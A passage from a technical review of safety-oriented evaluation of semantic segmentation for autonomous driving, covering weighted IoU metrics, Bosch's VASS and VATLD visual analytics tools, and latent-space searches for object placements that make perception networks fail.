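If every weight is 1, the score is the ordinary IoU. With 80 correct and 20 wrong pixels, that is 0.80. It falls to 0.67 if each error has a weight of 2 and rises to 0.89 if each has a weight of 0.5.

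The weight of an error depends on five criteria. An error counts for more if it lies close to the car, if there are many people around it, if the network's prediction was uncertain, if the predicted class is rare at that position in the training images, or if the confusion could lead to an injury. For the last criterion, the team built a table of penalties based on injury severity and the financial cost of such accidents. Labelling a pedestrian as drivable road carries the highest penalty.

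The method needs the labels, the network's class probabilities, the location statistics and a depth map, which Cityscapes provides. It doesn't need measured motion, because Breitenstein and colleagues assume a speed of 50 km/h for every pixel. The time to collision they use as the distance criterion is therefore proportional to distance. The assumed speed affects only the critical distance of up to 60 m, which includes about 35 m travelled during a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. The largest zone of Brüggemann and colleagues is 10 m too short by that standard.

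Two of the criteria, confidence and location, can work against the purpose of the score, which is a serious flaw in a test of pedestrians in unusual positions. If the network labels a pedestrian in the middle of the lane as road with high confidence, that confidence lowers the weight of the error. The location criterion lowers it too, because "road" is the usual class there. The distance and injury criteria raise the weight again, but the error still counts for less than if the network had been less confident.

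The experiments used one network, OCRNet. Weighting hardly changed its mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images (80.23% before, 80.35% after), but lowered it from 74.12% to 72.33% on a hand-picked subset with three images for each type of unusual situation. The weights also changed the order of these situations somewhat. By plain mIoU, known objects in unusual places were harder than known objects in unusual numbers (76.2% and 78.0%). But weighting lowered the score by 1.3 points for unusual places and 2.3 for unusual numbers, which the team takes as a sign that unusual numbers are more relevant. This evidence is weak because there were so few images.

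In another test, they relabeled part of a pedestrian as road in the network's output. The image's mIoU was then 60.67%, close to the single-image average of 61.47%, while the weighted score was 56.03%. They do not report the weighted score before the change, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the erased pedestrian.

### Correcting for size alone

A distant pedestrian can disappear from a score simply because the figure is small. Correcting for this takes no depth map, and the Cityscapes benchmark has had such a score from the start. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, defined the instance-weighted IoU as

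iIoU = iTP / (iTP + FP + iFN)

Here iTP and iFN are the counts of correct and missed pixels, with each pixel weighted by the average object size of its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. Suppose a network finds a pedestrian of 10,000 pixels, misses one of 400, and produces no false positives. The ordinary IoU is 0.96. If the average size is 5,200 pixels, each pedestrian contributes 5,200 weighted pixels, and the iIoU is 0.5. False-positive pixels (FP) are unweighted because they belong to no real object.

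The correction changed the order of models in the 2016 comparison. The Dilated10 network had the best IoU, at 67.1% against 66.4% for the Adelaide network, but Adelaide led on iIoU by 46.7% to 42.0%. Cordts and colleagues found that networks with an added smoothing step tended to smooth small objects away. When they shrank the correct labels by a factor of 16, enlarged them again and scored them as predictions, the IoU was 84.6% and the iIoU only 70.8%. Such gaps arise partly because the iIoU leaves out classes without separate objects, such as road and sky.

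In *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) compute an IoU for each class in each image before averaging. Where the labels separate objects, they also compute an IoU for each object, dividing the image's false alarms for a class among the objects of that class in proportion to their size. They acknowledge that this division is an approximation, but the per-image and per-object scores were usually very similar.

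In one study, researchers trained 15 networks and tested them on 12 datasets. On Cityscapes, U-Net's IoU for trucks was 65.6% and DeepLabV3's was 81.5% when they pooled all pixels, but the scores were 53.0% and 53.9% when they averaged over images. U-Net segments large trucks close to the camera poorly but finds small objects well. Across all networks, however, the pooled and per-image scores gave nearly the same ranking.

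Averaging only the worst 5% of images for each class made more difference. A DeepLabV3+ model with a large ResNet-101 backbone had a pooled mIoU of 80.9%, while a version with the lighter MobileViTV2 had 78.2%. On the worst images, the lighter version scored slightly higher, at 17.8% against 17.1%. Both scores are so low that the choice between the two models matters less than the failures they share. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the lowest scores come from wrong labels, so a tester has to inspect these images before attributing the errors to the network.

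Wang and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness by adding a training loss matched to the per-image score. DeepLabV3+ improved from 67.6% to 70.5% on that score, while its pooled mIoU stayed at about 80.7%. They repeated each training run three times, and the gain is far larger than the variation between runs. It shows better segmentation of ordinary images under a score that large objects no longer dominate. They did not move or resize any objects, so the gain isn't evidence of robustness to placement.

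Even these scores depend on a judgement about safety. If a network predicts a pedestrian in an image that has none, Wang and colleagues lower its score for the class that is actually there, such as road, but not its pedestrian score. They argue that overlooking a real object matters more than a few false pixels. However, a falsely detected pedestrian could make a car brake hard in front of a lorry.

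### Who decides what an error costs?

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) ranks driving scenes by risk for testing pedestrian detectors, using weights chosen by hand rather than learned from data. It describes these weights as a safety argument put into numbers. Pedestrians hidden by vehicles get 0.23, small or distant pedestrians 0.15 and dense crowds 0.08. Glare and motion blur get low weights partly because they were rare in the 1,000 frames available, so a different sample might have led to different weights. Distant pedestrians raise a scene's rank in this paper, while Brüggemann and colleagues exclude most of them. Both choices can be right, because a distant pedestrian is easier to miss but leaves the car more time.

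Assigning costs to errors can change the label map as well as the score. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019) considers networks that choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a network gives a pixel a 90% probability of being road and 10% of being a person. The usual rule picks the most probable class, road. If calling a person road costs 50 and calling road a person costs 1, choosing road has an expected cost of 5 and choosing person 0.9, so the cost-based rule picks person. The paper distinguishes egoistic costs, which favour the car's passengers, from altruistic ones, which favour the public. The usual rule isn't neutral either, since it treats all confusions as equally bad.

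The researchers who propose weights mostly concede the point. Cheng and colleagues treat all class confusions alike and invite readers to add their own principles. Breitenstein and colleagues say they did not aim for a universally valid cost table. *What should AI see?* (2022) proposes using public opinion to set such values, which would make them more legitimate but not necessarily safer.

A fixed penalty can also make a score useless for comparing detectors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a detector that finds five of nine objects with no false alarms but misses a cyclist. The likely death of the cyclist sets one factor of the score to zero, which makes the whole score zero. A second detector that found every object except the cyclist would also get zero.

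Reporting dangerous errors separately avoids the need to choose weights. *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) does this for pedestrians. Its main safety metric is how often the network labels road as sidewalk, and it reports the opposite error separately.

Another approach is to measure how an error affects the car's driving. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) explains that researchers can run the planning software once with the predicted objects and once with the true ones, then compare the results. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that such comparisons do not express an individual error as an understandable physical quantity. It instead scores each missed or phantom object by the effort needed to avoid a collision. Both approaches evaluate 3D objects,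 so a segmentation tester would first have to turn pixels into objects with a position.

Cheng, Brüggemann, Breitenstein and their colleagues each tested only one network, so their results don't show whether safety weights would change which network a carmaker should choose. Testing several networks under several plausible sets of weights would answer this. If the same network scored best under every set, the dispute over exact values would matter much less.

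### The pedestrian beside the path

A region of the image is a poor substitute for a region of the road, because it covers less width closer to the car. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and images 2,048 pixels wide, the critical region of Cheng and colleagues extends 15 m to either side at a distance of 50 m, well beyond most pavements, but only 3 m at 10 m. A pedestrian standing 10 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side is therefore outside the region, and the program deletes every error on that pedestrian. At 30 km/h, the car covers the 10 m in 1.2 seconds, long enough for someone running at 3 m/s to reach the middle of its path.

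Depth data would correct the shape of the region but wouldn't predict what the pedestrian does next. Brüggemann and colleagues list the pedestrian's movement among the factors that matter, but leave it out for simplicity, along with the car's planned route. Ordinary time to collision doesn't solve this, because a person standing at the kerb is not on a collision course. *EPSM* (2025), which combines how critical an object is with how severe a collision would be, notes that time to collision often covers only dangers in the direction of travel.

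*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) works out everywhere the pedestrian and the car could each reach, and finds the first moment when the two areas overlap. Suppose a pedestrian stands 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h and 2 m to the side of its path. At 3 m/s, the pedestrian could be in the path after 0.7 seconds, and the car arrives after 1.8 seconds, so the pedestrian counts as at risk even while standing still. On a narrow, busy street, however, almost everyone could step out before the car arrives, so the weights would hardly distinguish one pedestrian from another.

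The method also needs positions and speeds, which a single labelled photograph does not contain. Cityscapes could supply some of this, since the dataset includes the car's own motion and the 30-frame video clip that each finely labelled image comes from. When a tester moves a pedestrian to a new place in a still image, no earlier frames show how the person got there, so the tester has to assume a speed and direction.

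## Learning where objects appear in a road scene: the VASS system

VASS, the Bosch system, describes each object by its place in the scene and its apparent size. It shows developers how well a network segments objects in different places. He, Zou and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Where Can We Help?* at the IEEE VIS conference and published the journal version in 2022. They call it the first visual analytics framework for diagnosing and improving the segmentation of critical objects in autonomous driving. Visual analytics combines computation with interactive charts so that people can look for patterns the software was not programmed to find.

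A developer who knows only that a network's pedestrian IoU is, say, 0.70 can't tell whether to collect more photographs of distant pedestrians, of pedestrians in the road, or of neither. Bosch's *Visual analytics system to assess, understand, and improve deep neural networks*, a patent on an earlier tool for traffic-light detectors, similarly argues that average scores are too aggregated to explain when and why a model fails. Four of VASS's five authors are the patent's inventors. The patent also criticises two common ways of explaining a network. Changing one input and watching the output explains only that case, while a simple stand-in such as a decision tree gives an overview but may not match the network's behaviour.

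The traffic-light tool crops each light out of its photograph and compresses the crop into a few features, such as colour, brightness and rotation. Developers then view the detector's results arranged by these features. But the crop no longer shows where in the street the light was. VASS takes the same general approach but encodes an object's position, size and aspect ratio relative to the scene instead of its appearance. This encoding, which He and colleagues call a context-aware spatial representation, is used to summarise performance on existing images and to guide a search for new placements that make the network fail. A related patent application, *Visual Analytics System to Diagnose and Improve Deep Learning Model* (Gou, Ren and colleagues, 2023), describes the first step as deriving the spatial distribution of movable objects within a scene.

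### From a box to a code

The survey *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) identifies the model in VASS as a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses its input into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. In a conditional one, both networks also receive extra information, in this case about the scene. The standard form of this model, applied to bounding boxes, illustrates the idea, though VASS may use different inputs and settings.

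Each object enters as a box

b = (x, y, w, h)

with the centre at (x, y), width *w* and height *h*. Dividing by the width and height of the image puts all four numbers between 0 and 1. A pedestrian 27 pixels wide and 68 high in a 2048 × 1024 frame then has *w* = 0.013 and *h* = 0.066. The aspect ratio, 27/68 = 0.40, needs no number of its own because the width and height determine it.

The model receives the scene as a context *c*, for example a coarse label map showing road, pavement and buildings. During training, this map should omit the object itself. Otherwise the decoder could copy the object's position from the map and learn nothing about where such objects usually stand.

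The encoder, written q(z | b, c), gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code *z*. A random draw from this distribution goes to the decoder, p(b | z, c), which returns a reconstructed box b̂. The purpose of training is to make the real boxes probable in their real scenes. That probability is

p(b | c) = ∫ p(b | z, c) p(z) dz

where p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The integral over all codes is too expensive to compute directly, so training raises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

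log p(b | c) ≥ E[log p(b | z, c)] − KL(q(z | b, c) ‖ p(z))

*E* is the average over codes drawn from the encoder. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the standard normal. If the decoder's errors are normally distributed with a fixed spread, the first term reduces to a squared error, and training minimises

L = ‖b − b̂‖² + β × ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

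The sum runs over the dimensions of the code, and β sets the weight of the KL term. *NSS-VAEs* (2021), which uses autoencoders to find navigable ground in images, also combines a reconstruction loss with a KL loss.

The two terms conflict. A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a KL of zero but carries no information about the box. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL is 0.82 for a mean of 1 and 4.82 for a mean of 3. The encoder therefore uses extreme codes only for boxes that it could not describe otherwise, and common placements tend to lie near the centre of the latent space (the space of all codes).

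If β is too large, the codes carry almost no information and the decoder outputs an average box. For example, if equally many pedestrians are on two pavements, centred on columns 624 and 1,424 of the image, their average column is 1,024, in the middle of the road. If β is too small, the decoder reconstructs the training boxes well, but the latent space can have gaps, and the decoder turns points in those gaps into unrealistic boxes.

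### The same box on two roads

Take a level camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, mounted 1.5 m above the road. A 1.7 m pedestrian 25 m away appears 136 pixels high, with feet 120 rows below the horizon, and one metre sideways spans 80 pixels. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the code have one dimension and let it affect only the column:

x = m(c) + s(c) × z

Here m(c) is the centre of the right-hand pavement, which the model reads from the scene, and s(c) is the typical spread of pedestrians around it. The centre is 5 m to the right of the camera on a narrow street and 11 m on a wide one, and the spread is 1 m on both. A pedestrian stands at column 1,440:

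| Scene | Pavement centre | Spread | Code *z* | Density relative to *z* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow street | 1,424 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Wide street | 1,904 | 80 | −5.8 | 0.00000005 |

The box has the same position, size and shape in both images. On the narrow street, the pedestrian is near the middle of the pavement, but on the wide street the box is in a traffic lane, 5.8 m from the pavement's centre. A code of 0 would mean "middle of the pavement" on both streets, although the corresponding image columns are 480 pixels apart.

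A trained model would be less extreme, because real street scenes also contain people crossing. But the example still shows a problem with using probability to test realism. Moving the box up until the feet are only 60 rows below the horizon would make the person 3.4 m tall on a flat road. The model should give this box a low probability, as it does the pedestrian in the traffic lane. A cut-off on probability alone therefore can't reject the impossible placement while keeping the pedestrian in the lane, which a safety tester needs to try.

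### Evidence that a network can learn placements

Three years before VASS, Lee, Liu and colleagues trained a network to choose boxes for new objects in Cityscapes scenes (*Context-Aware Synthesis and Placement of Object Instances*, 2018). The network took a label map, reduced to 256 × 128 pixels, and a random code as input. When the team drew 100 codes for a scene, the network tended to place people on the pavement and cars on the road.

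Getting varied placements was harder. The team first trained the network against a discriminator, a second network that tries to distinguish real layouts from generated ones. The 100 codes then produced placements of a person in nearly the same spot every time, a failure called mode collapse. Requiring the network to recover its own inputs helped a little. The placements became more diverse once Lee and colleagues added a loss that combined reconstruction of real boxes with a KL term, much like the one above. A tester using a collapsed model would test nearly the same placement a hundred times and might believe they had covered the whole street.

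Lee and colleagues then turned the edited label maps into synthetic photographs and ran the object detector YOLOv3 on them, which found 79% of the added people. When they retrained their model without the discriminator that judged whether a box suited the layout, YOLOv3 found only 60%. This suggests that detection depends partly on context, though the model's parts were trained together, so removing the discriminator may have worsened the people's shapes as well as their positions. People in better placements were easier to detect, so testing only typical placements would overstate a detector's robustness.

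Crowd workers also compared a real object with an added one in two label maps. They mistook the added object for the real one 43% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. They saw label maps rather than photographs, so they could judge shape and placement but not lighting or texture.

### From codes to a picture of performance

Once every object has a code, a developer can attach the segmentation result to it. The program runs the network, computes an IoU for each object, and groups objects with similar codes. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians fall into three groups:

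| Group | Pedestrians | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| On the pavement | 800 | 0.84 |
| At the kerb | 150 | 0.72 |
| In the lane | 50 | 0.40 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 |

These invented figures show what He and colleagues want from their visual summaries. The overall average of 0.80 looks respectable, and the 50 pedestrians in the lane hardly affect it, but they are easy to spot when the results are grouped by code.

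The groups are unlabelled, so a developer can find out what a dimension of the code means by changing its value, keeping the others fixed, and looking at what the decoder produces. Wang and colleagues describe this method in another tool, SCANViz, where changing one dimension of an image code mainly changed the colour of the floor. For boxes, the developer would keep the scene fixed and watch the box move sideways, grow or change shape.

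The traffic-light predecessor's displays give an idea of how people work with such codes. Bosch lists a page of summary charts, a "performance landscape" that arranges results by the extracted features, and a parallel coordinates chart, which has one axis per feature and shows each object as a line. From these, the developer can open the street scene that contains a particular light.

Wang and colleagues describe the dimensions in VASS as orthogonal, meaning that each should capture a separate property. Position and size are hard to separate in a road scene because both change as a pedestrian gets closer, so a model may encode them in a single dimension that amounts to distance. That dimension would be easy to interpret, but it couldn't show whether the network performs poorly because objects are small or because they are near the horizon.

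Finding a weak group also doesn't establish why the model does poorly on it. The people in the lane may be crossing at dusk, and the poor light may be the problem rather than their position. VASS also generates new placements, so He and colleagues can do more than sort existing images.

### Heat maps, size bins and scene graphs

Bosch had already patented a simpler way to find a detector's weak spots. *Visual analytics exposure of image object detector weakness* (Alsallakh, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes pasting an object onto a background at many locations, running the detector each time, and showing the scores as a "detectability map" over the scene. This method needs no learned representation. It is probably the better tool for a fault tied to the image frame, such as the blind strip that zero padding produced in a traffic-light detector. Because the pavement occupies different pixels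 in different scenes, a code that describes position relative to the pavement would scatter that strip over many groups.

Averaging heat maps over different streets can obscure faults tied to the scene, because the same pixel may show pavement in one image and a traffic lane in the next. Pasting the object at one fixed size also makes it appear equally large at every distance, unless the tester rescales it for each row. The method can also require many runs: a grid of 64 × 32 locations takes 2,048 for one object on one background, or about a million for 500 backgrounds.

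Size bins take even less work, because they need only the labels. The paper introducing the Indian ISSU dataset used them to show that some methods fail on very large obstacles as well as small ones. *Visual Analytics Platform for Updating Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving Applications*, an earlier Bosch patent application (Gou, 2021), applies the idea to other object characteristics, but only those recorded in an image's metadata.

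The number of bins grows quickly when a tester combines properties. Ten columns, five rows, five sizes and three aspect ratios make 750 bins, so the 1,709 test obstacles in the cleaned version of Lost and Found would average about two per bin. A two-dimensional code with ten steps in each dimension has 100 bins, or about 17 obstacles per bin. This is a practical reason to use a compact representation, although the developer loses the plain meaning of a size bin and must trust that the code keeps the relevant information.

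Scene graphs preserve the meaning of a scene but omit most of the measurements. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines a scene graph as having a node for each object and edges for the spatial relationships between objects, such as "pedestrian in the car's lane" or "pedestrian behind parked van."

In 2024, software engineers at the University of Virginia presented S3C (Spatial Semantic Scene Coverage), which turns camera images into such graphs and measures how much of a test specification a dataset covers. Suppose a specification combines two objects (a pedestrian or a piece of cargo), three positions (the car's own lane, the next lane or the pavement) and two distances (near or far). A dataset with examples of nine of the 12 combinations has a coverage of 75%. In simulation, S3C distinguished the classes of input that cause failures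 better than existing techniques did.

S3C can identify which cases are missing from a dataset. A latent space learned from the same data would have few or no points there, and the gap would have no label. However, coverage doesn't measure accuracy, since a network can fail on a case that appears a hundred times in the dataset. A graph with only "near" and "far" also can't distinguish a tyre at the centre of the lane from one half a metre to the left. Testers could reasonably use a graph to check that the important cases are present and the latent space to look for weak spots within them.

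Scene graphs depend on the program that generates them. According to the 2026 paper, few freely available generators are easy to use out of the box, because the relationships that matter depend on the task. The paper names one generator for the CARLA driving simulator and uses another, RoadScene2Vec, for real videos. If a pedestrian or lane is detected wrongly, the graph will also be wrong.

Gou, Ren and others who worked on VASS later contributed to *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which uses large pretrained models to help experts examine groups of images on which an object detector fails. In one step, a language model generates three short keywords that summarize the errors in a group. The tool needs no metadata, and users can test their own hypotheses about why a group fails. Keywords could describe causes that a box can't, such as glare or an unusual costume, but they don't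 include coordinates, so a tester could not use them directly to move a pedestrian 40 pixels to the left.

### Pose, occlusion and depth

The four numbers in a bounding box specify its position and size, but don't describe what is inside it. A person standing sideways, a person bending over a pram and a narrow sign can all fit the same box. The aspect ratio helps a little, since someone lying in the road is wider than tall, but it doesn't show which way a pedestrian faces. Lee and colleagues used a separate module for shape and pose after the location module, because an object's location limits which shapes and poses are plausible. For example, a car in a straight lane usually shows its front or rear.

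Occlusion is more serious for a safety test because it can make a nearby pedestrian resemble a distant one. If a parked car hides the lower half of the pedestrian 25 m away, a box around the visible pixels is 68 pixels high and ends 52 rows below the horizon. On a flat road, an unobstructed box with these measurements would belong to a person nearly 2 m tall at a distance of 58 m. A model that uses only the box would therefore group the half-hidden pedestrian with people more than twice as far away.

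The context could correct this if the model learns to connect the lower edge of the box with the car below it, but nothing in the loss requires it to. Lee and colleagues left occlusion between objects to future work. Neither their label maps nor the box in the equations above includes depth. For Cityscapes and Lost and Found, a tester could add the object's distance, taken from the stereo images, as a fifth number, along with the share of the object that is hidden. Each addition makes the code more informative but requires more data to cover the possible values.

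### Placements with few examples

The model learns where objects appeared in its training images, which doesn't cover everywhere they can appear. In the Lost and Found dataset, obstacles lie mostly in the middle of the road. A model trained on it would therefore assign a low probability to a box at the kerb, although lorries lose cargo there too. The researchers chose where to put each object for the recorded drives, so the model partly learns their habits in placing objects.

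Its output is also least reliable in such places. Errors in single boxes average out over thousands of pavement pedestrians, but when the data contains only five pedestrians in a lane, the decoder can memorise them or blend them into neighbouring placements, and it may return a box of the wrong size for its row. The KL term adds to this risk because it pushes the codes together into one smooth distribution, so a gap in the data may not appear as a gap in the latent space.

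The performance summary has the same weakness. Suppose the IoU of individual pedestrians has a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the average is then 0.01 for 800 independent pedestrians, but 0.11 for five. A group of five could easily average 0.65 by chance when the overall average is 0.80. If the five come from successive frames of one video, they are closer to a single observation. A display should therefore show the number of objects and separate recordings beside every average, or developers may spend time trying to fix differences that are due to chance.

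To find out whether such a group is really weak, developers need more images of objects in that part of the scene. They can take new photographs, but this is slow, and dangerous when the objects are pedestrians in traffic. They can also move objects there in software.

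## Moving and resizing objects until the segmentation fails

VASS adds an object to a street photograph and moves it until the segmentation network misses it. The patent application for the method (Gou, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a display that lets the user compare the network's results with and without the added object. The comparison helps to avoid misleading results. If the network already labelled an empty stretch of pavement as "person", a pedestrian added there would score well even if the network hadn't recognised the figure.

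The program knows which pixels the added object covers, so nobody has to trace its outline by hand, and testing each new placement only requires running the network again. Related methods search over other properties. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (2020) proposes changing an object's appearance while keeping its pose, and pixel attacks add faint noise to the whole photograph.

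### The search as an optimisation

The abstract by He and colleagues gives no formula for the search, but a standard form is easy to write down. The decoder turns a code *z* into a box that suits the scene, and the program scales a cut-out object to fit the box and pastes it in. Let Q(z) be the IoU that the segmentation network then reaches on the object. The search has to

minimise Q(z), subject to ‖z‖ ≤ r and |h × C / (v × H) − 1| ≤ t

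The limit *r* keeps the code near the centre of the latent space, where the common placements lie. If the code has two dimensions and follows a standard normal distribution, the share of placements within the limit is 1 − exp(−r²/2). Setting *r* = 2.45 therefore restricts the search to the most typical 95% of placements.

The limit *t* keeps size and position consistent. The flat-road equation gives an object's height as h × C / v, where *h* is the height of its box in pixels, *v* is the number of rows from the horizon down to the box's lower edge, and *C* is the camera height. With *t* = 0.2, the calculated height may differ from the object's real height *H* by up to 20%, which leaves some room for slopes and camera pitch. The program should also use the scene's label map to reject any box whose lower edge falls on a parked car or a wall.

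### Eight placements of one pedestrian

Suppose a tester adds a pedestrian 1.7 m tall to an empty street. One dimension of the code sets how far the pedestrian stands from the middle of the pavement, and the other sets the pedestrian's distance from the car. The values below are invented. An IoU under 0.5 counts as a miss.

| Placement | Code | ‖z‖ | IoU | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
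| Pavement, 25 m | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.86 | yes |
| Pavement, 50 m | (0.3, 1.4) | 1.43 | 0.74 | yes |
| Kerb, 25 m | (−1.0, 0.2) | 1.02 | 0.78 | yes |
| Kerb, 50 m | (−1.0, 1.4) | 1.72 | 0.58 | yes |
| Lane, 25 m | (−2.0, 0.1) | 2.00 | 0.66 | yes |
| Lane, 50 m | (−1.9, 1.3) | 2.30 | 0.31 | yes |
| Lane, 80 m | (−1.9, 2.4) | 3.06 | 0.05 | no, too rare |
| Lane, 50 m, box twice too high | (−2.1, 0.9) | 2.28 | 0.12 | no, person 3.4 m tall |

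Across the six permitted placements, the worst IoU is 0.31, the mean is 0.66 and the network misses one pedestrian in six (17%). Across all eight placements, the worst IoU is 0.05, the mean is 0.51 and the network misses three in eight (38%). The network is the same in both cases, so a failure rate means little unless the tester also states the limits on placement.

The six placements aren't equally common, either. Weighting each by its probability density in the latent space raises the mean to 0.77 and lowers the share of failures to 3%. These weighted figures better estimate how often the network would fail in ordinary traffic, provided the model has learned the real distribution of pedestrians. But they barely reflect the pedestrian in the lane at 50 m, the case a safety tester most needs to know about.

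Position and distance also interact. Moving the pedestrian from the pavement to the lane at 25 m lowers the IoU by 0.20, and moving from 25 m to 50 m on the pavement lowers it by 0.12. A tester who measured only these two effects and added them up would expect an IoU of 0.54 in the lane at 50 m and count the pedestrian as found. The actual value is 0.31, a failure that separate charts for position and size would not show.

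A search can follow the slope of the IoU instead of trying every placement. From the kerb at 25 m, the IoU falls by 0.12 per unit towards the lane and by about 0.17 per unit of distance. The program would therefore move the figure mainly away from the car and partly into the lane, then measure the slope again. It can get stuck in a shallow dip in the IoU, so a careful tester starts it from several places.

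Such a search returns a single bad point. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, instead learn a distribution of environment settings that cause trained agents to fail. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) is closer to VASS. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder, searches its latent space for inputs that make a traffic-sign classifier fail, and sorts the hard cases into clusters. In segmentation testing, clusters could separate "distant pedestrians in the lane" from other weak spots that a single worst case would leave out.

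### VATLD: the same kind of search on traffic lights

*VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020), which describes the traffic-light tool that preceded VASS, presents a search of this type in full. The tool changes a traffic light's appearance but not its position, so its results don't measure robustness to placement. They do show how a latent search works and how far its repairs can be trusted.

The team cropped 10,683 lights from the training images of the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset and resized them to 64 × 64 pixels. A variational autoencoder then learned to describe each crop with 32 numbers. It minimises

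L = MSE + γ |KL − C| + μ × colour loss + ν × feature loss

MSE is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. The KL term is the same as in the model for boxes, except that training pulls it towards a target *C* (here a capacity, not the camera height). This target rises to 20, so the codes gradually carry more information. The colour loss penalises a reconstruction if a separate classifier assigns it the wrong colour. The feature loss compares the internal features of the original and the reconstruction, which makes the images look more realistic. The aim is a disentangled representation, in which each number controls one visible property, such as brightness.

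To attack a light, the program encodes it, changes the code slightly in 512 random ways, decodes each version, pastes it back into the street scene and runs the detector. The detection score is the highest confidence of any box that overlaps the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5, or zero if there is no such box. From the 512 scores *f*, the program estimates which way to move:

∇ = (1 / Kδ) × Σ σ × (f − mean) / standard deviation

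Here σ is a random draw, δ = 0.5 scales it, and *K* = 512. Suppose the code had only one dimension and the four draws 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 gave scores of 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Positive changes lower the score, so the formula gives a negative slope of −1.57. The program subtracts 0.01 times the slope from the code, which changes the code by +0.016. It repeats this step up to 500 times and stops when the score falls below 0.5. The method doesn't need access to the detector's weights, so it works with any detector.

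Each of the 32 dimensions may change by at most two standard deviations. Changing all of them by that much moves the code a distance of 11.3, about twice the typical distance of a random code from the centre (5.7) in a standard normal distribution. The search could therefore produce lights quite unlike the original, although it stops at the first failure and most changes were probably smaller.

The base detector found 7,286 of the training lights, and the search made it miss 6,830 of them (93.7%). The other 456 aren't proven safe, because the published algorithm estimates the slope once and then follows it in a straight line, so it can miss a failure in another direction.

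Gou and colleagues also turn the length of the search into a robustness score. They divide the change in each dimension by the limit of two standard deviations, then average over all dimensions. If a code had two dimensions and the detector failed after changes of 1 and 0.5 standard deviations, the score would be (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. A light that the detector still finds at the end of the search scores 1.

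### What the testers found, and what retraining changed

Bosch testers who explored the results saw that the detector did worse on red lights than on green ones, partly because very bright red lights were more common in the test images than in the training images. The detector also scored poorly on dark lights of ambiguous colour, even though the training data contained many of them, so more examples of the same sort might not have helped. These lights were dark because of distance, shadows from trees and buildings, or a partly blocked view. The testers also found unlabelled traffic lights, and false alarms on pedestrian signs and the rear lights of cars.

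The team tried three repairs, each time fine-tuning the base detector on the original images plus new ones:

- 940 generated lights, about half bright red and half yellow.
- 3,401 adversarial lights from the search, half of the total (which the paper gives here as 6,803). The other half became a test set.
- The same 3,401 plus 1,242 further adversarial versions of dark, ambiguous lights. To make these more varied, the program held colour, darkness and three random dimensions fixed while it searched over the rest.

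The table gives the average precision, for which higher is better. Values for the retrained detectors are means of five training runs.

| Detector | Adversarial lights | Real test photographs | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.368 | 0.478 | 0.752 | 0.560 | 0.599 |
| 940 bright red and yellow lights added | – | 0.493 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.643 |
| 3,401 adversarial lights added | 0.528 | 0.504 | 0.732 | 0.682 | 0.600 |
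| 4,643 adversarial lights added | 0.564 | 0.518 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.599 |

The last three columns also refer to the real photographs. The score on adversarial lights isn't zero before retraining, presumably because average precision also counts boxes that the detector reports with low confidence.

The gain on adversarial lights is large, and the variation between runs is at most 0.017. The gain on real photographs comes entirely from yellow lights. In the last row, yellow improves by 0.198, red stays level and green falls by 0.036. The overall score weights each class equally, even if yellow lights are rare on the road, so a driver might meet more newly missed green lights than newly found yellow ones.

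The 940 bright lights helped with red, where the gain of 0.044 is almost five times the standard deviation between runs. The gain for yellow, which Gou and colleagues also call significant, could easily be chance, since it is only 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.033.

### VASS on fallen cargo and pedestrians

He and colleagues tested VASS in two case studies, one on fallen cargo and one on pedestrians. According to their abstract, they measured an improvement in both after acting on what they learned from the system. The abstract doesn't give before-and-after scores or name the networks, the datasets, or the placements that caused trouble.

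The abstract is therefore evidence that the method has run on both kinds of object and that its developers measured a benefit. It doesn't state the size of the benefit, so pedestrian IoU could have risen from 0.70 to 0.71 or from 0.40 to 0.70. It also doesn't specify the repair. By analogy with VATLD, the obvious repair is to add images with objects in the failing placements to the training data, but a developer could also collect new photographs of such placements or find an error in the labels.

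Plausible positions are probably harder to learn for fallen cargo than for pedestrians. Pedestrians usually appear in predictable places, while cargo can lie almost anywhere on the road. A plausibility limit learned from staged scenes could therefore stop the search from trying a realistic position, such as a box lying half on the kerb.

### Was it the position or the pasting?

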